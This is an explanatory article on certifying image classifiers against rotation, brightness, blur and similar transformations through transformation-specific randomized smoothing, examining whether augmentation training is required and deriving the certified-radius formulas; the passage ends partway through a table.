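# Training on randomly transformed images to make image classifiers certifiably robust to rotation, brightness and similar changes

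## What is being certified, and the claim about training

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting them until their outputs match the labels on a large set of pictures. A trained network can label new pictures accurately and still switch to a wrong label when someone brightens, turns or blurs a picture, even though a person sees the same object.

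Certification tries to rule out such failures by proof. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label for one picture stays the same under every change in a stated range. In *TSS* (short for Transformation-Specific Smoothing), which appeared at the security conference CCS in 2021, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) developed certificates for brightness, contrast, blur, translation, rotation and scaling. They trained their networks on randomly transformed pictures before certifying anything, and they said certification requires this training. This claim could mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

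### One picture, one parameter

A photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a standard test set of labelled photographs, measures 224 by 224 pixels after the usual cropping. Each pixel has three colour values, so the photograph consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full intensity). Brightening it by 10% means adding 0.1 to each number.

Li and colleagues write a change such as rotation or brightening as a function φ(x, α), which takes an image x and a parameter α and returns another image. For brightness, the parameter is a single number b, and φ(x, b) = x + b. For rotation, it is an angle. They call φ a semantic transformation if the new image keeps the meaning of the old one. The attacker may choose any α in the attack range S, for instance any brightness shift from −40% to +40%, but cannot alter the image in any other way. For a classifier h, the goal is to show that h(x) = h(φ(x,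 α)) for every α in S.

Whoever chooses the range of transformations assumes that they preserve the image's meaning, and the proof does not test this. A large enough increase in brightness turns the panda into a white rectangle. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, treats a 30-degree rotation as generally harmless but makes a partial exception for questions about spatial relations, because turning a picture can change which objects are to the left of others. Li and colleagues also slightly idealise the brightness function by leaving out clipping, so a pixel at 0.8 that goes up by 0.4 becomes 1.2, where an ordinary image file would stop at 1. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which "semantic" refers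 to changes that a text prompt describes, such as making an object rounder.

Much of the earlier work on certificates measured a change by pixel distance instead, often using the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures against every change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, and 12% against every change below 3.0. Brightening the panda by 10% is a change of 0.1 times the square root of 150,528, the number of pixel values in the picture. Li, Weber and colleagues put this at about 38.7 in *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, the slides to the same work. A certificate of radius 3.0 therefore covers a uniform brightening of less than 0.8%, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary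 image file, which is too small a change for a viewer to notice.

Enlarging the radius does not help. The method of Cohen and colleagues adds random noise to the pixels, and they estimate that certifying a radius of four times the noise's standard deviation takes about a hundred thousand noisy copies. A radius of 38.7 would therefore need noise with a standard deviation near 10. Pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so that much noise would completely obscure the panda.

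Rotation also produces large pixel distances, but it does so by moving edges. When a picture turns by 10 degrees about its centre, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves about 17 pixels. Where the edge of a black ear moves across white fur, pixel values change by most of the range between 0 and 1. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images close in pixel distance look alike, but images that look alike need not be close. They also found that training a network to withstand small pixel perturbations does not make it withstand rotations and translations. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore stated their guarantees in terms of the transformation's parameter, such as the angle, so a brightness shift of 0.1 counts as 0.1 however many pixels the picture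 has.

### Attacks tried and parameters covered

Papers in this field often report three percentages, and one experiment shows how they differ. Li and colleagues took 500 ImageNet test images and a classifier they had trained and prepared for certification against brightness shifts of up to 40% in either direction.

The classifier labelled 361 of the 500 unaltered pictures correctly, a benign accuracy of 72.2%. They then tested it with three attacks. The simplest draws 100 shifts at random from the range and counts a picture as a failure if any of them produces a wrong label. The other two concentrate on the ends of the range or move the parameter step by step towards a higher error. Under the strongest attack, the classifier still labelled 352 pictures correctly, an empirical robust accuracy of 70.4%. For 350 pictures, the label was correct and they could prove that no shift in the range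 would change it, which gives a certified accuracy of 70.0%.

The last two figures differ by two pictures, which survived every attack but have no proof. They may be safe, or a brightness change that nobody tried may still cause an error. A gap this small hardly matters, but for translations of up to 100 pixels, 346 pictures survived and only 250 have a proof, which leaves 96 in doubt.

More testing does not close the gap, because the range is continuous and any finite set of trials leaves some values untested. Searching for the worst value is also unreliable. Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient, the standard method for finding pixel perturbations, often gets stuck when the attacker controls an angle and an offset, and that a plain grid search over these parameters finds many failures that the gradient misses. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that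 a defence with only empirical support can usually be broken by an attack designed for it, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy against any attack within the stated conditions. Those conditions are narrow, so a certificate for brightness does not cover an image that has also been rotated by five degrees.

The certificates of Li and colleagues rely partly on random sampling, so "proof" here allows for some chance of error, which they set at 0.1% at most per certificate.

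### Smoothing over random copies

The sampling comes from randomized smoothing. This method takes an ordinary network, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier around it. To label the panda, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of the photograph, changes each at random, runs them all through the base classifier and outputs the most common label. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues made the copies by adding noise to the pixels. For brightness, Li and colleagues added the same random amount to every pixel in a copy, and they used 100,000 copies per picture.

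Suppose, as in the slides by Li and colleagues, that the base classifier outputs "panda" on 80% of the copies, "monkey" on 15% and "cat" on 5%. The random shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero. Now an attacker brightens the photograph by b before it reaches the smoothed classifier. Each copy then carries the attacker's shift plus a random one, and because two brightness shifts add up to a single shift, the effect is only to slide the bell curve sideways by b. For small b the old and new curves overlap almost entirely. Whatever the base classifier does elsewhere, the share of "panda" cannot have dropped far, and as long as it provably stays ahead of "monkey" the smoothed label cannot change. From the percentages one can work out how far the curve may slide, and that distance is the safe range. (Rotation lacks this neat property. Turning a picture twice by 15 degrees gives slightly different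 pixels from turning it once by 30, because each turn recomputes values on the pixel grid, and Fischer and colleagues name this as the main difficulty in extending the method.)

With a bell curve of standard deviation 0.4, which Li and colleagues used for brightness on ImageNet, the figures of 80 and 15% give a safe range of about 0.38 in either direction. The method would therefore certify this panda for shifts of up to 30%, but not for shifts of up to 40%. At 40%, the panda would count as a failure in the certified accuracy, even though the label is right and perhaps no shift within that range would change it. Cohen and colleagues call such methods "sound but incomplete", meaning that they issue no false certificates, apart from the small sampling error, but may fail to certify a picture that is safe.

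Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve. A procedure that never issued a certificate would be sound, but its certified accuracy would be 0%. Smoothing behaves much like that procedure when the base classifier is poor on the random copies. If the classifier's outputs scatter over a dozen labels, no label leads by enough to give a safe range. The base classifier can also be consistently wrong. A network that output "panda" for every picture would be provably robust to any transformation, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, would be about 0.1%. Nontrivial certified accuracy requires a base classifier that correctly labels most of the random copies for most of the pictures.

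### The claim, and three ways to read it

In appendix K.1, Li and colleagues observe that an undefended model, one trained only for clean accuracy, is very vulnerable even to simple random attacks. They conclude that to obtain nontrivial certificates, "we require the model itself to be trained to be robust against semantic transformations". They train the network on randomly transformed images, with parameters drawn from the distribution that will later produce the random copies or from a similar one, and add a penalty for inconsistent outputs.

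Poor results under attack suggest that certification will fail, but they don't prove it, because an attack needs only one bad parameter to succeed, while smoothing only needs the base classifier to be right most of the time. Suppose an undefended model mislabels the panda for one brightness shift in a hundred, whether the shift comes from an attacker or from the smoothing distribution. A random attack with 100 tries would break it about 63% of the time. Yet the model would be right on 99% of the random copies, which is more than enough for a certificate.

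Li and colleagues provide better evidence by trying to certify an undefended model directly, against a combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast. They applied the same smoothing to three kinds of network: an undefended one, their own, and one trained with AugMix, a different augmentation recipe aimed at image corruptions in general. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the certified accuracies were 0.0% for the undefended network, 0.4% for AugMix and 58.2% for their own. On ImageNet they were 0.0%, 0.0% and 32.8%. The gap is large, and the AugMix result indicates that randomly altering the training pictures is not enough if the alterations are of the wrong kind. But the test combines four changes. For brightness alone, they give no certified accuracy for undefended models because, they say, those models are not smoothed.

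The mathematics does not support the strict reading of the claim, that no useful certificate exists without augmentation training. Cohen and colleagues state that their theorem holds however the base classifier was produced. It requires accuracy on the random copies, and training is one way to get that. Brightness provides a simple counterexample. If a classifier first subtracts each picture's average pixel value, the shift b cancels, so x and x + b give exactly the same output for every b as long as there is no clipping, even if the training included no transformed pictures. The weaker claim that an ordinary network will not become accurate on the copies by itself is more plausible. For pixel noise, Cohen and colleagues argue that heavily noisy pictures hardly overlap with natural ones, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on natural pictures to handle them. Natural photographs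 do vary in brightness, though, so how far the argument carries over is an empirical question.

The claim is false if it means that the training is sufficient, as Li and colleagues' own results show. They trained and smoothed one ImageNet model with random translations whose standard deviation was 20 pixels, then tried to certify it for translations of up to 100 pixels. Its benign accuracy was 70.0%, but its certified accuracy was 0.0%. The 100-pixel limit was five standard deviations, and sampling 100,000 randomly translated copies of an image can certify only about four, so even a base classifier that was right on every copy would have failed. With a standard deviation of 30 pixels, the certified accuracy was 50.0%. Training without smoothing does even less. Engstrom and colleagues report that adding random rotations and translations to the training improved robustness only marginally on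 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The most modest reading is that augmentation training is the most practical way to get a base classifier that is accurate on random copies. In keeping with this, Li and colleagues say that they did not fully explore training methods and expect better ones to improve their results, and Cohen and colleagues suspected the same of theirs. But how practical the training is depends on how much benign accuracy it loses, which varies with the transformation. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, an undefended network has a benign accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.2% for their brightness model and 46.2% for their model for rotations within 30 degrees, which also has to handle heavy pixel noise.

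## How undefended models fail under simple image changes

In 2015 Fawzi and Frossard showed that small rotations and translations could make networks misclassify images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Engstrom and colleagues credit them with the first such finding. Most of the measurements below come from papers written between 2017 and 2021, which tested networks with designs from 2014 to 2016, such as VGG16 and ResNet-50. These results are old, but they come from the period in which Li and colleagues decided that a network needs training on transformed images before anyone tries to certify it.

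### Rotations and translations

Engstrom and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width in each direction (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). Black pixels filled any areas left empty by the rotation or shift.

Four tests, which varied in effort, looked for transformations that made the networks fail. The weakest applied one random transformation to each picture, and a stronger one drew ten and kept the worst. A gradient search started from a random angle and offset, then took 200 steps to increase the network's loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. A grid search tried every combination of 31 angles and five offsets along each axis, or 775 versions of each picture.

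On ImageNet, the classifier labelled 76.0% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63.4% after one random transformation, 47.8% on the worst of ten and 31.4% under the grid search. The corresponding figures for the CIFAR-10 classifier were 92.6%, 60.9%, 20.1% and 2.8%. Under the gradient search, accuracy was 63.1% on ImageNet and 62.7% on CIFAR-10, so trying ten random transformations reduced it far more than 200 gradient steps did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and offset and found many low peaks where such a search gets stuck. An attacker therefore needs only to submit pictures and read the labels, without access to the inside of the network.

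Rotation reduced accuracy more than translation did. When the attacker could change only the angle, the grid search lowered accuracy to 45.0% on ImageNet and 24.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.4% and 66.2% when the attacker could change only the offset. The networks also failed when rotation did not cut off the corners of the picture. Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained networks on these padded pictures. ImageNet accuracy under the full grid search was 15.4%, even lower than without the padding.

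They also tried rotating and moving the training pictures at random within the attacker's range. Under the grid search, this raised accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten points. Their introduction calls the gain marginal on CIFAR-10 too, but their own figures contradict this. Against translations alone, the retrained ImageNet network was less accurate than the original (45.7% compared with 60.4%). Its accuracy after one random transformation improved from 63.4% to 68.6%, though, and smoothing depends on that kind of average. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture worked much better against the grid search, reaching 52.8% on ImageNet with no loss on unaltered pictures, but it took about six times as long.

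Training against small pixel perturbations did little to help on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under the grid search only from 2.8% to 6.0% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 points. On MNIST it did harm, and accuracy fell from 26.0% to 1.2%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations and translations, the drops in accuracy roughly added up.

### Colour shifts and false reassurance

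Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed the colours of images while keeping the shapes in them intact. They described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). They then shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaving the value unchanged. A red car might become a green one of the same shape and brightness. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image, widening the range of saturation shifts with each try so that milder changes came first.

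Hosseini and Poovendran attacked an undefended VGG16 network by shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 pictures, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network misclassified more than 14% of the pictures on the first try, which changed only the hue. The accuracy of a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 trained on colour-shifted pictures as well as the originals kept 69.1% accuracy under attack and 89.9% on unaltered pictures, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected it to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change. They relied on their own judgement that a person would still recognise the objects, which is easy to accept for classes as broad as "frog", "ship" and "truck".

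Li and colleagues cite this work for the statement that brightness and contrast attacks succeed 91.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, but that number does not appear in it. They most likely subtracted from 100 the 8.4% accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network under the colour attack. If so, the 91.6% is the error rate of a defended network under an attack that held brightness fixed, and it includes the 12.7% of pictures that the network got wrong without any attack. The corresponding error rate for the undefended VGG16 is 94.3%.

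For ImageNet, Li and colleagues quote attack success rates of 71 to 100% and cite the work that introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of test pictures with corruptions such as fog, snow and blur at set levels of severity. No attacker searches for the worst setting in ImageNet-C, so its error rates are not attack success rates in the usual sense. The range also fits poorly with their own measurements. At the highest severity, their undefended network mislabelled only 43.2% of the brightened pictures, though it mislabelled 95.8% of those with altered contrast. Their direct attacks on undefended networks are much better evidence than these borrowed figures.

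Networks with certificates for small pixel changes can fail in the same way. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. In one example, they made a change to an ImageNet photograph that was large in pixel distance but hard to see. The classifier mislabelled the altered photograph and gave the wrong label a certificate of radius 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

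The Shadow Attack can change every pixel by a different amount. Penalties keep the change smooth, limit the average shift in each colour channel and keep it similar across all three, so the result looks like soft shading. To produce a false certificate as well as a wrong label, the attack optimises the shading over 400 noisy copies of the picture at once, until the base classifier gives most of them the same wrong label. This worked for every picture on which the classifier did not abstain. A stricter version that only made pixels lighter or darker succeeded on 98.5%.

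The certificates were still true, because each one guarantees only that the label stays the same within a certain distance of the attacked picture, and the original picture lies outside that distance. On CIFAR-10, the false labels had larger certificates on average than the labels of natural pictures (0.65 compared with 0.47 at a noise level of 0.5). On ImageNet, the attacked pictures had clearly smaller certificates at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe larger certificates as their general result. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet. Their attacker controls thousands of values, so its success rates are weak evidence about a uniform brightness shift. The attacks do show that a large pixel-distance certificate is no sign that a label is correct.

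### Brightness, contrast and the number of tries

Li and colleagues also ran their three attacks on undefended networks, using 500 test pictures from each dataset. A picture counts as a failure if the network mislabels it even once during an attack. The Random attack draws its parameters uniformly from the attack range. Random+ draws them from a U-shaped distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours the ends of the range, because Li and colleagues expected most failures at large angles and shifts.

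The third attack is called PGD, after projected gradient descent, the standard method for pixel perturbations, but it does not compute a gradient for the transformation's parameters. It starts from a Random+ draw and tries moving each parameter up and down by a tenth of its range. It keeps the move that increases the loss most, then repeats the procedure from there, ten times in all. It does not apply to translations, which shift the image by whole pixels.

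The table gives the accuracy of the undefended networks under the Random attack, which already does most of the damage.

| Dataset and attack range | Unaltered | 10 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 74.4% | 31.6% | 26.6% | 21.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, contrast and brightness ±40% | 74.4% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, rotation within 30° | 74.4% | 47.8% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
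| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 74.4% | 55.2% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 88.6% | 57.8% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast and brightness ±40% | 88.6% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 30° | 88.6% | 31.6% | 27.4% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| MNIST, brightness ±50% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

For brightness alone, the Random attack finds most of the failures in ten tries that it finds in a hundred, and Random+ needs even fewer tries. With ten, Random+ lowers the ImageNet network's accuracy to 22.8%, about as far as Random does with fifty, so the failures seem to lie mostly near the ends of the range. For rotation, the advantage is much smaller: after ten tries, accuracy is 45.0% under Random+ and 47.8% under Random. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the angles that fooled their ImageNet classifiers were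 scattered across the range, with safe angles in between.

Contrast adds a second parameter, c, so the pixel value x becomes (1 + c)x + b. For example, with c at −40% and b at +40%, black turns medium grey while white stays white, and the picture looks washed out. There are far more combinations to search, so the number of tries matters more. The ImageNet network still classifies 20.8% of the pictures correctly after ten tries, but only 1.2% after a hundred. An empirical robust accuracy therefore means little unless the number of tries is reported with it.

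Comparisons between attacks need the same caution. Li and colleagues conclude that PGD is typically the strongest attack when the number of starting points is small. With ten starts, it leaves 1.8% accuracy on ImageNet for contrast and brightness, while ten random draws leave 20.8%. But each start involves ten rounds with four trial moves, so ten starts require about 400 versions of each picture. A hundred random draws reduce accuracy slightly more with a quarter as many versions.

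On ImageNet, a PGD attack on brightness leaves the undefended model with 21.8% accuracy, even with a hundred starts. Li and colleagues' text attributes that figure to random brightness changes, but their table lists 19.6% for the Random attack.

Some of these ranges are wide. The blur on CIFAR-10 has a radius of up to 4 pixels in pictures only 32 pixels wide, and a person might well misclassify some of the results. Still, most of the pictures kept enough information to be classified, since Li and colleagues' trained model labelled 65.8% correctly under the same attack, compared with 3.4% for the undefended network. In the brightness test, Li and colleagues do not clip pixel values, so a bright sky can end up brighter than an ordinary image file allows. Clipping would keep the sky within the range the network was trained on but might remove detail, so the 19.6% could be too low or too high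 for brightened pictures that someone could actually save.

### Where undefended networks hold up

On MNIST, the undefended network loses two percentage points of accuracy to brightness shifts of up to 50%, and it still reaches 94.6% under contrast changes of up to 50%, probably because white strokes on a black background remain easy to read when the background turns grey. But its accuracy drops to 12.2% for rotations within 50 degrees and to 0.0% for translations of up to 8 pixels, so MNIST is an exception only for brightness and contrast changes.

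On ImageNet, the undefended network does about as well under rotation as the model trained for it, and better under scaling. After 100 random tries, the undefended network classifies 40.0% of the pictures correctly for rotation and 50.0% for scaling, while the models that Li and colleagues trained for these changes get 37.8% and 37.4%. The rotation gap is only 11 pictures out of 500, and it disappears under the strongest attacks (37.0% for the undefended network, 37.8% for the trained one). The scaling gap remains at 13 points under those attacks.

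Under attacks that only rotate or only scale the image, the undefended network is at least as accurate as the trained models. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to defeat even an undefended model, which is hard to reconcile with rotation cutting its accuracy from 74.4% to 40.0%. The second, more convincing explanation is that the trained models lost a great deal of ordinary accuracy because they also had to cope with heavy pixel noise. Without an attack, the rotation model reaches only 46.2% and the scaling model 50.8%. The trained models do keep more of their accuracy under attack, about 82% compared with the undefended network's 54% for rotation, and 74% compared with 67% for scaling. When the attacker may also change the brightness by up to 20%, the undefended network falls to 22.4% for rotation, while the trained one stays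 at 37.4%.

Random cropping during training may explain part of the undefended network's resilience. Standard ImageNet training shows the network a randomly chosen section of each photograph instead of the whole. Engstrom and colleagues trained one ImageNet network without these crops. Its accuracy was 5 points lower on unaltered pictures, 11 points lower under a grid search over rotation angles (34.2% instead of 45.0%), and 15 points lower under a grid search over translations. Cropping thus gave some protection even against rotation, which it does not imitate.

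The same may hold for Li and colleagues' undefended network, which came from a public software library, but this is an inference. It seems natural for scaling, because enlarging a crop to fill the frame also enlarges the object, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test scaling. Crops cannot explain the whole difference between the datasets, because standard training on CIFAR-10 uses them too, and Engstrom and colleagues measured only 24.7% there under the grid search over angles. Still, if crops do contribute, "undefended" is a slightly misleading name for an ImageNet network, because its ordinary training already includes a mild form of augmentation training.

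### Tests of newer models

More recent tests use much larger models, but none of those described here searched for the worst brightness shift or rotation angle for each picture and checked whether the model still labelled it correctly, so their results are not directly comparable with the 19.6% for brightness on ImageNet or the 21.6% for rotation on CIFAR-10.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, two families of general-purpose networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A classifier built on CLIP correctly labelled 68.4% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, 66.3% after changes in brightness and 67.3% after changes in contrast. With DINOv2, the figures were 86.6%, 85.7% and 86.4%. Blur lowered accuracy more, with an out-of-focus effect reducing it by 8.3 percentage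 points for CLIP and 4.4 for DINOv2.

Liu and colleagues call these models generally non-robust, mainly because the lists of numbers shift noticeably when the picture changes. The accuracy figures for brightness and contrast barely support this, but they are averages over ranges meant to resemble ordinary photo editing, and worst-case accuracy can be much lower. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, accuracy after one random transformation was twice as high as under the grid search. Liu and colleagues did not test rotation, and their 2026 test used models from 2021 and 2023 rather than the newest systems.

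Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words, are also sensitive to small image changes. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, at least one of several small shifts of the picture changed the answer to a multiple-choice question for about 16 to 17% of the pictures. Padding or cropping had a similar effect, and rotation had a larger one. When all the changes were tested, at least one changed the answer for 37.6% of the pictures, but these changes included writing text across the picture, which is not a transformation in the sense used here.

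A model can also change its answer without making an error, because the new answer may correct a wrong one, or the rotation may change the correct answer, as it can when the question is about what is on the left. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) therefore separates questions whose answers may change under rotation from those whose answers should not, such as whether there is an elephant in the room.

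*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell if one picture was a rotated copy of another. Half of the pairs were, so guessing would score 50%. On photographs rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. On sketches they scored 92.3% and 86.5%. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, they scored only about 76% and 77%. Some smaller open models almost always answered "no", and one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised only 0.5% of the rotated photographs.

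This is harder than labelling a rotated picture, because a model can label both pictures "guitar" without detecting that one is a rotated copy of the other. Qiu and colleagues found higher accuracy when they asked only whether the two pictures contained the same object.

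## Why the proof needs accuracy on transformed images

An image's smoothing certificate depends on the share of its randomly transformed copies that the base classifier labels correctly. We can use that share and the distribution of the random transformations to calculate how far an attacker can move the transformation parameter before the smoothed label could change. We can also use the same relationship to calculate how accurate the base classifier must be to certify a given range.

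### From a share of copies to a safe range

Let ε be the random parameter, so that φ(x, ε) is one random copy of the picture x, and let p(y | ·) be the base classifier's output for the label y. Li and colleagues define

q(y | x) = E[p(y | φ(x, ε))],

where E is the average over the possible values of ε. If the base classifier names one label per copy, q("panda" | x) is the share of copies that it calls a panda. The smoothed classifier outputs the label with the highest q. Nobody can compute q exactly for a large neural network, so the certificate relies on two bounds that come from sampling. For the top label q is at least p_A, and for every other label it is at most p_B.

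If an attacker brightens the picture by α, the bell curve of random shifts moves by α. How far the share of "panda" falls depends on which copies the base classifier gets right, but p_A is only the share it gets right. The proof therefore assumes the worst case, which is the base classifier that the attack harms most among all those that are right on a share p_A of the original copies.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies this worst case. It uses the ratio of each shift z's probability density after the attack to its density before. The worst classifier is right exactly where this ratio is lowest, because the attack reduces the probability density of those copies by the largest factor. When a bell curve moves towards brighter values, the ratio rises steadily with z, so the worst classifier is right on every copy darker than some threshold and wrong on every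 brighter one.

The threshold follows from Φ, the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. For example, Φ(1) = 0.841, because 84.1% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. If the random shifts have standard deviation σ, a classifier that is right on a share p_A has its threshold at σΦ⁻¹(p_A). After the attack, the share below the threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − α/σ). By the mirror image of this argument, a rival label can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + α/σ). The top label stays ahead as long as

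|α| < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved this formula for pixel noise, and Li and colleagues generalised the argument to other transformations and noise distributions. When there are several parameters, each with its own standard deviation σ, we divide each change by its σ and take the square root of the sum of the squares. The result must be less than half the difference between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B).

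Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) note in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that, in practice, Cohen and colleagues simplify further by setting p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the other copies had the same wrong label. They issue no certificate when p_A is below 0.5. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For the panda with 80% of the copies classified correctly and σ = 0.4, this lowers the safe range from 0.38 to 0.34.

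### What a brightness certificate requires

If σ is again 0.4 and an attacker may shift the brightness by up to 0.4 in either direction, the radius must exceed one standard deviation, so p_A must be above 0.841. The base classifier can therefore mislabel almost 16% of the copies without invalidating the proof. These numbers come from the formula, not from experiments.

Suppose an undefended network labels the panda correctly for every shift within ±0.3 and wrongly for every larger one. About 54.7% of the random shifts fall within ±0.3, so p_A is about 0.547 and the certificate covers only about ±0.05. To certify ±0.4, a network like this would have to label the panda correctly for all shifts within about ±0.56, which is well outside the attacker's range.

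The ±0.05 is pessimistic, because the smoothed classifier in this example would keep its label up to about ±0.19, even if all the mislabelled copies had the same wrong label. The formula does not take into account that the errors lie on both sides. Its result must also hold for a network that labels every darkened copy correctly and fails as soon as the brightening exceeds 0.05, because that network has the same p_A.

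A network that is right throughout the attack range must also be right on half of the random copies that fall outside it, whatever the value of σ. This rule gives the ±0.56. With σ = 0.4, 31.7% of the copies fall outside ±0.4, so the requirement is substantial. With σ = 0.15, fewer than 1% do, and the network only needs to be right within about ±0.43. But it may then mislabel only 0.4% of the copies, which leaves much less room for errors inside the range.

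Sampling limits how narrow the noise can be. Even if the base classifier labels all 100,000 copies correctly, its true share p of correct labels could be slightly below 1, because it would still get every copy right with probability p to the power of 100,000. Setting this probability to 0.001, the error allowed per certificate, gives p = 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, no picture can get a radius above 3.81σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

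For brightness shifts of ±0.4, σ must be at least about 0.105, which is easy to arrange. The limit matters more for large translations. With σ = 20 pixels, the limit is 76 pixels, too small for a range of 100. With σ = 30 pixels, the limit is 114 pixels, but a certificate for 100 pixels still requires a p_A of 99.96%. The classifier can then make at most 43 errors in 100,000 copies, and in practice fewer, because p_A is somewhat lower than the observed share of correct classifications.

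### Which transformations fit the formula

The derivation assumed that the attacker's shift and the random shift add up to one shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)).

The function γ_α, which gives the combined parameter, must be smooth and must never map two values of β to the same result. If the combined parameter is α + β, the transformation is additive and the formula applies directly.

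Brightness shifts add up only if pixel values are not clipped. If a pixel at 0.8 is raised by 0.4 and the image file clips it to 1, a random shift of −0.4 then takes it to 0.6 instead of back to 0.8. The result is not a brightened or darkened copy of the original picture, so p_A contains no information about it. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that they certify the brightness change without clipping, whereas a competing method, Semantify-NN, certifies the change followed by clipping. Their guarantee covers a saved picture if the attacker's shift pushes no pixel out of range, but any brightening violates this condition if the picture has even one fully white pixel.

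Clipping usually changes the image too much to be treated as an extra pixel perturbation. If brightening pushes 1% of the panda image's 150,528 values past the maximum by 0.2 each, clipping them moves the image by about 7.8 in ℓ2 distance. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 can certify robustness only up to a distance of at most about 1.9.

Li and colleagues also treat translation as additive when mirrored pixels fill the empty strip, but this does not seem to be exactly true for a finite image. If a row of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 moves one place to the right and then back, the 4 is lost and a mirrored 2 or 3 takes its place. The translation certificate therefore appears to need the pixels outside the frame as well, unless the implementation keeps them. When black pixels fill the strip instead, they accept that additivity fails and note that one can test every whole-pixel shift, since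 there are finitely many.

Gaussian blur is additive if one measures it by the squared radius of the blur. Blur can only increase, so Li and colleagues draw the random amounts from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. If its mean is m, the condition becomes

α < −m · ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

In the paper's ImageNet setting, for example, m is 10 and the attacker may blur the image with a squared radius of up to 36. Without an attack, 97.3% of the random copies have a squared radius below 36. After an attack of 36, every copy has a squared radius of at least 36, so only the most blurred 2.7% of the original copies can still occur. In the worst case, all of the base classifier's errors are among these copies. To keep a majority, it may mislabel at most half of them, so p_A must exceed 98.6%.

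With the same variance and p_A, exponential noise generally gives a larger radius than the other distributions Li and colleagues compared. It also gave the highest average radius for blur in their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Brightness and contrast changes together are resolvable but not additive. If an attacker reduces the contrast to 60%, a random brightness shift has more effect relative to what remains of the picture, as if the bell curve it is drawn from were 1.67 times as wide. Li and colleagues first calculate how far this widening could lower the share of correctly classified copies, then apply the formula for shifts to the lower share.

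The values in the table follow from the conditions above and show how much the required accuracy varies. The contrast row assumes a standard deviation of 0.4 for both random changes, with contrast measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Attack to certify | Random changes | Share of copies that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift of 0.4 | Gaussian, σ = 0.4 | 84.1% |
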